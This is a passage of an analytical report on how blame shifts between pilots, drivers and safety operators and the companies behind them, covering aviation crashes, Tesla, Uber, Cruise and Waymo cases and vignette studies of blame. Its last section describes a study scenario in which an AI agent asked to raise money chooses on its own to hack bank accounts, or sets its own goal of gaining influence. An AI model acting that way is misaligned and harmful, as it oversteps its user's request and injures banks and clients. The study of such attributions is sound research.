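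On 28 September 2026, in a second French case, the Paris criminal court gave the Spanish airline Swiftair the same maximum fine for involuntary manslaughter, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). Swiftair owned the aircraft that crashed in the Sahel in July 2014 while flying for Air Algérie. In that accident too, ice blocked sensors and the crew did not recover from a stall.

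### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of Air France 447 had to fly the aircraft after its autopilot disconnected, whereas the crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had to counter automation that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Lion Air 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

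Both aircraft had a flight-control program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. MCAS compensated by moving the tail surface to bring the nose down. Each aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, so MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again.

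Before the first crash, the flight manual did not explain MCAS. Boeing had assumed that a malfunction would look to pilots like a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew, and that they would respond within seconds by using two cut-out switches. In September 2019 the NTSB criticised that assumption because Boeing had not examined how pilots would react when a failed sensor set off several other alerts at the same time. The switches are a weaker reason to blame the pilots in the first crash, because nobody had told them about the system the switches disabled.

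Boeing's early public statements nevertheless drew attention to the crews. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later found that a Boeing press release from November 2018 had selectively highlighted facts from an Indonesian report that suggested pilot error and poor maintenance, and had not disclosed that an internal review had already identified MCAS as a safety issue. In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, $1 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying them. In April 2019, after the second crash, Muilenburg had said that the pilots did not completely follow Boeing's procedures. The next month Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transportation committee, said that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

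These claims had some basis. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely after a third pilot in the cockpit suggested using the cut-out switches. The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, but they could not move the tail surface by hand at the speed they were flying, so they turned the electric system back on. The final Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, the missing information in the manual, a badly calibrated replacement sensor, gaps in the maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency.

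*Fight for flight* (Prahl, Leung and Chua, 2022) analysed an online forum where professional pilots argued about the crashes at length. A dominant line of argument treated human and machine as rivals, each gaining only at the other's expense. That framing leaves little room for the responsibility of the manufacturer, which decided how the two would work together.

The US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, not with killing anyone. The charge was that the company had deceived the group within the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decided what training pilots needed. Under a settlement in January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept to the terms. Of that money, $1.77 billion (about 70%) was compensation for airlines, $500 million went to the victims'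 families, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. The settlement attributed the deception to two of Boeing's technical pilots and said that senior management had not facilitated it.

Mark Forkner, the more senior of the two employees, was the only person to face criminal charges over the MAX. He had handled Boeing's dealings with the FAA about manuals and training, but had not designed MCAS. Prosecutors said that he learned in November 2016 that MCAS could operate at low speeds and hid this from the FAA. They had a message in which he told a colleague that he had basically lied to the regulators without knowing it. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had kept him in the dark and that he was a scapegoat. On 23 March 2022, a jury in Texas deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud. The acquittal did not prove that he was a scapegoat, but it left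 the settlement resting on the conduct of an employee who had been acquitted and another who had not been charged.

The case against the company then ran for more than three further years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | The Justice Department finds that Boeing has breached the 2021 settlement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. |
| July 2024 | Boeing agrees to plead guilty and to pay a second penalty of $243.6 million. |
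| 5 December 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejects the plea deal, mainly over how it provides for choosing an independent monitor. |
| May 2025 | The Justice Department agrees not to prosecute. Boeing is to pay or invest over $1.1 billion: $243.6 million as a penalty, $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for safety and compliance. |
| 6 November 2025 | O'Connor dismisses the charge at the government's request. |

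O'Connor had written in 2023 that Boeing's crime might be the deadliest corporate crime in American history. When he dismissed the charge, he said he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest but had no authority to refuse it. A lawyer for the families said they would appeal. Boeing had paid far more than Air France and Airbus but had no conviction, while the two European companies had been convicted and given fines that were very small for companies of their size. How the three rank in blame therefore depends on whether it is measured by payments or verdicts.

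### What made it possible to revise the first accounts

Flight recorders were indispensable in the Air France case. Searchers covered 6,300 square kilometres of the Atlantic in 2010 and found nothing. They located the wreckage in April 2011, at a depth of 3,900 metres, and a month later recovered both recorders, which held about 1,300 flight parameters and two hours of cockpit sound. The data first counted against the pilots because they showed the nose-up inputs, and the crew would have taken most of the blame if the investigation had stopped there. Investigators later used the data to reconstruct which warnings had sounded and what the displays had shown, which helped the pilots.

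After describing the sequence of events, the BEA decided it needed to understand the pilots' behaviour better and set up a group that included pilots, a doctor and a specialist in cognitive science. Aviation authorities have long had a duty to do this kind of work. In the United States, as the historian of science Peter Galison points out, they have had to report on each accident and produce a "probable cause" since 1938.

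Even independent investigations can involve national interests. When Ethiopia's investigators published their final report on flight 302 in December 2022, both the NTSB and the BEA objected that it did not adequately cover the crew's performance. Boeing is American, and the Ethiopian state owns the airline. International rules give the other countries in an investigation a right to comment, so readers could compare the accounts.

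Certification records show what a manufacturer assumed before anything went wrong. The court that convicted Airbus counted its classification of the probe failure as "major" among the company's faults. The criminal charge against Boeing was based on the record of what its employees had told the FAA. Records of earlier incidents were just as important in the Air France case. The court used them to examine what the companies already knew, and investigators used them to compare the crew with others who had met the same fault. Without that comparison, it is very hard to tell whether a pilot was careless or was an ordinary pilot facing an impossible task.

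But evidence was not enough by itself. By July 2012 the BEA had published most of the facts about training, displays and earlier incidents on which the court relied in 2026. In between, two sets of judges declined to hold the companies criminally liable. The case survived because the families and the pilots' unions kept pursuing it. One union, the SNPL, had been a civil party since the investigation opened and spoke for the dead pilots. SNPL's *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) says the union considered it unacceptable to put the responsibility on the pilots alone.

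Most accidents receive far less effort than this. Air France 447 and the MAX crashes became famous partly because many people died and the dispute over responsibility lasted so long, so they are a poor guide to how often blame moves from the operator to the company. Measuring that would require comparing the first reports with the final findings across a large set of accidents, including small ones. A crash that kills two people in a private plane may get one news story and a short official report, and if the story wrongly blames the pilot, few people will read a correction.

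All the pilots in these famous crashes died, so no court had to choose between punishing them and punishing the companies. Prosecutors often face that choice in other cases. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, US investigators again found serious failings at the company, but the operator was alive to face charges.

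## Road crashes: drivers, safety operators and manufacturers

Cars with automated features differ in how much they leave to the person inside. A Tesla on Autopilot needs a driver who watches the road constantly. A prototype robotaxi carries a safety operator, an employee who monitors the car and takes over if it fails. A robotaxi in driverless service has nobody at the wheel. If blame follows control, it should shift from the person to the company as the person's job shrinks. American cases from 2018 to 2026 partly fit this pattern, but blame also depended heavily on whether a jury, a prosecutor or a regulator was judging.

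### A distracted driver on Autopilot

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, and talking to an airline on the phone to book a flight. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he dropped the phone and bent down to pick it up. As he did, the car ran a stop sign on a two-lane road in Key Largo and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at about 60 mph in a 45 mph zone. McGee had his foot on the accelerator. Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student, and Dillon Angulo were on a date and standing beside the Tahoe. Benavides died and Angulo was severely injured.

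Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. Their lawyers argued that the car should have had a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane, and geofencing, which would have stopped Autopilot from working on that road. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

Tesla instructed drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways with limited access, but the car let McGee switch it on elsewhere. When he ignored its alerts for long enough, the car recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot until he put the car in park and then back into drive. He collected 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, one of them on the drive that ended in the crash. The strikeouts were evidence against both McGee, who kept ignoring warnings, and Tesla, whose system detected this each time but still let him keep using Autopilot.

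Tesla blamed McGee alone. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that he had overridden the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. But *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (Condon, 2025) reports that he also told the jury he had trusted the technology too much and had expected it to warn him and brake. He was describing automation complacency, though a driver who has killed someone has an obvious reason to explain the crash that way.

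In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It also awarded punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Tesla's bill works out as follows:

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for both victims | $59m for the estate + $70m for Angulo | $129.00m |
| McGee's share | 67% of $129m | $86.43m |
| Tesla's share | 33% of $129m | $42.57m |
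| Punitive damages, Tesla only | set by the jury | $200.00m |
| Tesla's total | $42.57m + $200m | $242.57m |

McGee does not have to pay his share of the damages, because he had already settled with the victims for an undisclosed sum and was not a defendant at the trial. The jury assigned him two thirds of the fault and Tesla one third, but Tesla owes almost three times McGee's $86.43 million share. The percentages and the money therefore give opposite impressions of whether the jury mainly blamed the driver or the manufacturer.

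The outcome also depended on who the victim was. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that in most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing. If the driver had been the victim, the same jury findings could have left Tesla owing nothing.

The two sides also fought over the car's data. Public investigators take charge of the flight recorders after an air accident, but here Tesla held the data on a crash for which the victims were suing it. According to Condon, the plaintiffs' side found video and data that Tesla had not handed over, and these helped to reconstruct the last moments before the crash. Tesla said its failure to hand them over was a mistake. The judge found no bad faith but let the jury hear about the failure, and Tesla argues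 that this turned the jury against the company.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Before the trial, Tesla had rejected the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of what it now owes.

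### The case against the verdict

Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade associations joined, makes the fullest outside argument for Tesla.

Florida law requires juries to judge a design by the technology available when the manufacturer made the product. The Chamber argues that none of the three missing features was standard in 2019, so ordinary buyers could not have expected them. Braking for obstacles outside the lane would also have made the car more likely to stop for things that were not there, and the car behind might have hit it. Tesla adds in its motion that none of the most advanced 2019 cars tested could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed.

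These points are strong against the braking claim but weaker against the other two. Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, already used a camera to check where the driver was looking and worked only on mapped highways. Tesla's own instructions ruled out roads like the one in Key Largo. One of the plaintiffs' experts also thought that a longer lockout after a strikeout would have prevented the crash without requiring a better sensor. Tesla replies that this is speculation, and nobody can know how McGee would have driven that evening without Autopilot, as people also drop phones in ordinary cars.

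The Chamber also warns that the verdict could encourage manufacturers to leave out driver assistance, even if the technology would have saved lives. The plaintiffs claimed that this car needed geofencing and a driver camera because it had Autopilot, so a manufacturer could reduce its legal risk by not offering such a system. This is a serious objection, but it assumes that Autopilot made driving safer for people like McGee. If Autopilot encouraged drivers to look away on roads it could not handle, the verdict gives manufacturers a reason to fix that.

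The brief argues that the law requires no warning of an obvious danger, and that everyone knows it is dangerous to speed past a stop sign while looking for a phone. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla had made the danger less obvious. The evidence included statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, about "superhuman sensors", and a 2016 video, staged by Tesla, with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

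The punitive damages seem more likely to be overturned than the finding of fault. Florida allows them against a manufacturer only for conduct close to reckless disregard for human life. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow them in another Autopilot case because the system met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. Federal courts applying Florida law normally have to follow such decisions.

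Even if Tesla deserved punishment, the punitive damages may be too high. A Florida statute caps them at three times the compensation. Judge Bloom based the cap on the full $129 million, which makes it $387 million and leaves the award intact. The Chamber argues that the cap should be based on Tesla's $42.57 million share. The cap would then be $127.71 million, and Tesla would owe a total of $170.28 million. The Chamber also thinks the US Constitution may limit punitive damages to an amount equal to that share, which would reduce the total to $85.14 million. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also cites a pre-trial agreement that it says sets a limit of three times the compensation.

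The Washington Legal Foundation, which also filed a brief for Tesla, makes a simpler objection in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026). It argues that punitive damages exist to punish wrongdoing, and that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a firm could bear a third of the fault for a death and still have acted recklessly. Tesla's 33% share does not establish whether it was reckless, which depends on what it knew and how it responded.

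### Tesla's other cases

Tesla had already won a trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver had been drinking, and according to Marquette, the jury had no trouble clearing the company. Some later reports overlook this trial. Insurance Journal wrote that earlier lawsuits had ended without a trial, and Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, wrote that Tesla lost badly the one time it did not settle. Juries therefore do not always find against Tesla, but two trials with such different facts cannot show how an average case would go.

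Most of the other cases never reached a jury. One driver was playing a game on his phone when his car hit a concrete barrier and he died. Tesla settled with his family just before the trial. In February 2023 Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died when his Model S, on Autopilot at about 70 mph, hit a fire truck parked across a Californian motorway at the scene of an earlier accident. His brother, a passenger, was seriously injured.

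In the Mendoza lawsuit, a driver's family blamed Tesla despite the driver's inattention. They alleged that Tesla and Musk had misrepresented what Autopilot could do, which led Mendoza to trust the car too much. In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria let this claim go forward and called the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading. A trial would have examined Musk's public statements in detail, but Lambert reported in September 2026 that Tesla had settled confidentially.

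A Tesla hit Johna Story, a 71-year-old bystander, after she got out of her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sunlight. The Tesla was using the more advanced Full Self-Driving system, which the driver still has to supervise despite its name. Story's daughter sued both Tesla and the driver, and the case settled on undisclosed terms, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026).

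Story's death also led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to open an investigation that continued after the lawsuit ended. The regulator found crashes in which Tesla's system had not detected that glare or dust was blocking its cameras, or had alerted the driver too late to react. These failures affect how much blame the driver deserves, because a driver can only take over in time if the car gives enough warning.

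Drivers can also blame the machine. A Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that the driver said the car was on Autopilot, and that the woman's family sued both the driver and Tesla. The NTSB then found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. This first technical evidence weakened the driver's account, whereas in the Air France 447 crash more evidence eventually helped the pilots. The finding does not by itself clear Tesla, since the jury in McGee's case gave the company a third of the fault even though he too had his foot on the accelerator.

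Criminal law has so far focused on the driver. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in Gardena, California, hit another car and killed two people. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. It was believed to be the first felony case against someone using a partly automated driving system, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Riad pleaded no contest in 2023, and the court sentenced him to two years' probation.

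### The safety operator in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez, a test car operator for Uber, was behind the wheel of a modified Volvo in Tempe, Arizona, while Uber's experimental system drove. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but never identified her as a pedestrian or recognized that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had also made emergency braking depend on Vasquez by switching off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking and not letting Uber's system brake hard in an emergency, as The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* reports. When Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking system, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 tests.

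The NTSB nevertheless found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because she was looking at her personal phone throughout the trip. It listed three failures by Uber as contributing factors, and attributed them all to an inadequate safety culture: poor assessment of safety risks, weak oversight of operators, and no adequate means of dealing with operators' automation complacency. Further contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

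The Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasized Uber's role more than the formal finding did. He called the collision the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organization that had not made safety its top priority, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The summary of the full report also describes an investigation focused on Uber's safety culture. Visual Expert, a human factors website, describes as surprising the Board's decision to point to Vasquez in its probable cause after accepting so much evidence against the company.

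One explanation is that a probable cause usually describes the last thing that went wrong. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reports that the Board also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to act. This was stronger evidence against Vasquez than the accident record contained against the Air France pilots, because she needed to look at the road, while they faced false readings and a stall warning that stopped as the stall got worse.

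But human factors research suggests that Uber had given Vasquez a job that people do badly. Complacency built up over many earlier shifts might explain her lapse, and the Board criticised Uber for lacking adequate safeguards against it. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge described for watching an uneventful display cannot explain the lapse, because Vasquez had been operating the car for only 19 minutes.

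Prosecutors cleared Uber about eight months before the NTSB voted on its findings in November 2019. Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose attorney's office had taken part in a safety campaign with Uber and passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. On 4 March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. According to Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash*, she gave no reasons, but she recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

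Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the court that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, replied that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash had only been a matter of time.

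Because of the plea, no jury decided what she was looking at. The police and the NTSB believed she was watching *The Voice*, a television show, on her personal phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. If her lawyers were right, her employer's own system distracted her, and much more of the blame belongs to Uber. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*, and pulled its test cars out of Arizona.

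Vasquez fits the idea of a moral crumple zone fairly well. She was the lowest-ranking person involved, she had not chosen the braking arrangement, and she was the only one to receive a criminal sentence. Yet unlike the people in Elish's clearest examples, she could easily have prevented the harm in the few seconds that mattered. Her case is better evidence that blame did not extend beyond the operator than that she deserved none.

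### Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi and drove away. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked but still hit the woman, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

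At first, Cruise's public account focused on the human driver who had started the accident. Both that account and the company's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. An investor quoted in Techyes' *California dmv suspends cruise robotaxi permit safety* (2023) noted that the decision applied only to Cruise, while Alphabet's Waymo, a rival, kept running a paid service in the same city. The regulator had blamed Cruise's conduct rather than driverless cars in general.

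In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay about $2.1 million over what it had told, or failed to tell, the authorities: $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a federal criminal case over a false report. It also settled with the injured woman, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023. With no safety operator in the car, the dismissals over how Cruise had handled the incident fell on senior staff, nine of whom lost their jobs the next month. About 900 other employees, roughly a quarter of the workforce, lost theirs in the cutbacks that followed, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

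A recent Waymo crash is a better test than the Cruise case of whether people blame a firm more when there is no driver, because Cruise had also kept silent about the dragging. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl who was running across a street near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA the same day, and the agency opened an investigation of Waymo's vehicles. The NTSB also began an investigation, and its preliminary finding was that the girl was crossing in the middle of the block, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. NHTSA asked whether the software was fit to drive near a school, whereas investigators of a similar crash with a human driver would have asked whether that person was paying attention.

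Police can fine a human driver who passes a stopped school bus, but a fault in self-driving software can affect a whole fleet. After officials in Texas documented at least 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in a single school year, the company recalled the software in its fleet, as Blad (2026) reports. Waymo has since issued further recalls, including one over cars that drove into freeway construction zones. It noted in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that it owns every vehicle affected by that recall. Because Waymo develops, owns and runs the cars, it cannot blame a careless buyer or an inattentive driver as Tesla can.

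The problem continued after the recall. In November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame, and another seemed to try to get around a police traffic break. From 11 November the DMV barred the company's cars from California's freeways, calling their driverless operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them, including those outside the DMV's authority, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Rules the DMV approved in April 2026 also allow police to cite the company that owns a driverless car for a traffic violation, according to Zhou's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (2026).

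### How far the blame moved

| The human's job | Criminal cases | Civil claims | Regulators and investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving with assistance (Tesla) | A court convicted Riad. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla over his crash. | One jury cleared Tesla and another gave it 33% of the fault. Many cases settled. | NHTSA is investigating Full Self-Driving. |
| Supervising a test car (Uber) | Vasquez pleaded guilty. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. | Uber settled with the victim's family. | The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failures as contributing factors. |
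| None (Cruise and Waymo) | Cruise paid $500,000 over a false report. | Cruise settled with the injured woman. | The DMV suspended Cruise's permits and barred Waymo from freeways. Both firms recalled software. |

Removing the operator shifted attention to the company, partly because hardly anyone else was left to blame. A Tesla driver or a safety operator can absorb blame that might otherwise reach the company. Because a robotaxi's passenger can't do this, only the company, other road users and the victim remain. The company's share of the blame therefore rises, even if nobody is any angrier with it than they would have been if a driver had been in the seat.

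However, Tesla still faced a large civil verdict even though a driver was present. The Tempe crash fits the order least well, because Vasquez took all the criminal blame although she was supervising the car rather than driving it and had less to do than a Tesla driver. One reason is that her whole job was to watch, so failing to watch looked like not doing her job at all.

In criminal law, some of the blame may have disappeared instead of passing to companies. Prosecutors charged Riad and Vasquez over the deaths, but the criminal case against Cruise was about a false report, much as the one against Boeing was about deceiving a regulator. This resembles Danaher's retribution gap, in which a harm leaves nobody to punish for causing it. However, the San Francisco victim survived and a human driver had hit her first, so prosecutors had a much weaker case for charging Cruise with the injury. A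 death caused by a driverless car alone would be a better test of whether the gap exists.

McGee, Tesla and Uber all settled claims without publishing the terms, so the public record of who was blamed is incomplete. A large payment might show that a company expected a jury to blame it, while a small one might show only that a trial would have cost more. Tesla may also have wanted to keep Musk's statements from the Mendoza jury, whatever it thought of its chances of winning. Lambert thinks Tesla is paying to avoid verdicts, but outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing the sums.

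The cases that reach a jury are also unrepresentative. In the trial Tesla won, it could blame a drunk driver. Before the trial it lost, it turned down a $60 million settlement, presumably because it expected to do better in court. No two real crashes differ only in what the human was supposed to be doing, but experimenters can create such a pair by describing the same crash to all participants and changing only the driver's role.

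## Experiments on whom people blame, the human or the machine

Psychologists call this kind of comparison a vignette experiment. Each participant reads one randomly chosen version of a short invented case and rates the parties in it. If the ratings differ between versions, the likely reason is the feature that was changed.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame the human or the machine more, partly because some put both in the same story while others put them in separate stories.

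### Cars with two drivers

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and six co-authors, 2020) reports studies of how people assign blame when a car kills a pedestrian. Most of the cars had two drivers, one who steered and one who watched and was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. Either could be a human or a machine. A machine that steers while a human watches resembles Tesla's Autopilot, and the reverse resembles Guardian, a Toyota system that can override the person at the wheel. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. In most of the studies, some participants rated the car and others rated the company that made it, so the ratings of "the machine" are partly ratings of the company.

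When the watching driver needlessly swerved into the pedestrian, only that driver was at fault, and participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. Among 786 Americans in the first study, the average blame rating was 87 for a human who did this and 84 for a machine, while the partner who had done nothing wrong got less than 20.

The results changed when both drivers were at fault, because the car was heading for the pedestrian and neither of them turned it away. Participants then rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the paper, gave the averages for a second study with 779 people, which also included cars with a single driver:

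| Who fails to avoid the pedestrian | Rating of the human | Rating of the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| A human driving alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| A machine driving alone | 32.6 | 75.6 |
| A human driving, with a machine watching | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| A machine driving, with a human watching | 70.2 | 59.5 |

A machine driving alone got the same rating as a human driving alone. When the two shared the task, the machine's rating fell by 16 to 27 points, but the human's fell by no more than 6. This difference is close to what the moral crumple zone theory predicts for supervised systems. The table also shows that people gave some blame, 33 points, to the person inside the fully automated car, who had no control over it and no part in the crash.

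The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. When Awad and Levine presented the story as a realistic newspaper article to 375 people from the same online platform, the gap was 10.7 points. When the polling company YouGov showed the same article to a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was 2.6 points, which is too large to be chance but would matter little in a single case. The set-up was otherwise identical, so the change of participants is the most likely explanation.

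Awad and Levine concluded that juries would tend to excuse manufacturers when driver and car both fail, and that federal safety rules might therefore work better than lawsuits. A gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence for that. The jury in the McGee case put most of the fault on the driver but also found Tesla at fault.

Other research suggests that people overlook how hard the supervisor's job is. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame these drivers even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. The Path Model predicts that people would not blame drivers in such cases. Either participants overestimate what a supervising driver can do, or they blame the driver even though they know the driver could not reasonably have avoided the crash.

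### Cars with one driver

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, reached an apparently opposite result. Each of their stories had one driver, human or machine, who made a mistake and crashed. In the first experiment, 198 people each read six stories set in simple or complex driving situations. In the second, 317 people each read five stories, and the experiment added novel situations, such as one where the only way past a stationary vehicle was to cross the central line illegally. Participants blamed machines more than humans in both experiments, although the result for simple situations in the second was inconclusive.

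This effect was also small. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the type of driver explains less than 2% of the variation in blame in the second experiment, while the difficulty of the situation explains more than a quarter. Average blame was about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. People considered what a driver could reasonably manage, at least when the story made the difficulty plain.

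Franklin and colleagues could not explain why participants blamed machines more than humans. Participants expected machines to make more mistakes, so they were not blaming them out of disappointment in a driver they had thought superior. They may instead hold machines to a higher standard. People who trusted automated cars more also blamed them more, which fits that explanation, but trust accounted for only about 3% of the variation.

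The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Awad and Levine found that people blame a machine less than the human in the same car, but Franklin and colleagues never put a human and a machine in the same car. The papers conflict directly only on cars with a single driver, where one team found no difference in blame and the other found a small one. Edmond Awad worked on both papers. The car studies suggest that people will more readily blame an AI agent if nobody was watching it, and more readily blame an engineer who approved its command.

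### An AI that hacks a bank

An AI agent, unlike a car, can choose its own way of reaching a goal. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies on how this affects blame, with participants from Britain and the United States. In the basic story, a man asks an AI system to "generate money quickly" and does not mention any crime. The system decides that hacking bank accounts is the best way to do it, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

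In Study 1, 50 people rated the AI and the user on separate scales from 0 to 100. Blame averaged 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user. Participants also thought the AI had done more to cause the loss (80.4 against 42.2) and had been better able to foresee it (67.9 against 38.1). When asked for their reasons, 26% cited intent or foresight, 20% cited autonomy, and 18% cited a broken norm.

The later studies changed parts of the story. Their average blame ratings were:

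| Version of the story | AI | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the AI to hack the bank | 47.4 | 86.7 | |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 | |
| The AI sets its own goal and chooses hacking | 73.2 | 49.4 | |
| Roles swapped: the AI orders the man to hack the bank | 57.3 | 87.1 | |
| Roles swapped: the AI asks for money and the man chooses hacking | 25.9 | 93.9 | |
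| The user orders hacking, and the developer had ignored a warning from its tests | 49.2 | 87.5 | 77.8 |
| The user asks for money, and the developer had skipped proper tests | 68.5 | 36.4 | 82.2 |

Study 2, with about 160 people, covered the first three versions. Participants put most of the blame on whoever chose the means, which was the user when he ordered the hacking and the AI when he had asked only for money. But the version in which Brown orders the hacking also describes him as a malicious user, and he knowingly commissions a crime, so his 86.7 reflects his intentions as well as his control. A cleaner test would have had him suggest an innocent but risky method, such as rebuilding a live database table.

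Making the AI still more autonomous had no effect on how much participants blamed Brown. In the third version, he only tells the system about his political projects and his wish to pay for a campaign, and the system decides by itself to acquire money and influence. Participants gave him a blame rating of 49.4, almost the same as when he asked for quick money. This counts against the responsibility gap theory, which predicts that his blame would fall further. It is also odd, since he had asked for nothing. Perhaps some participants wanted a human to blame, and he was the only one in the story.

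### The same act by a human and by an AI

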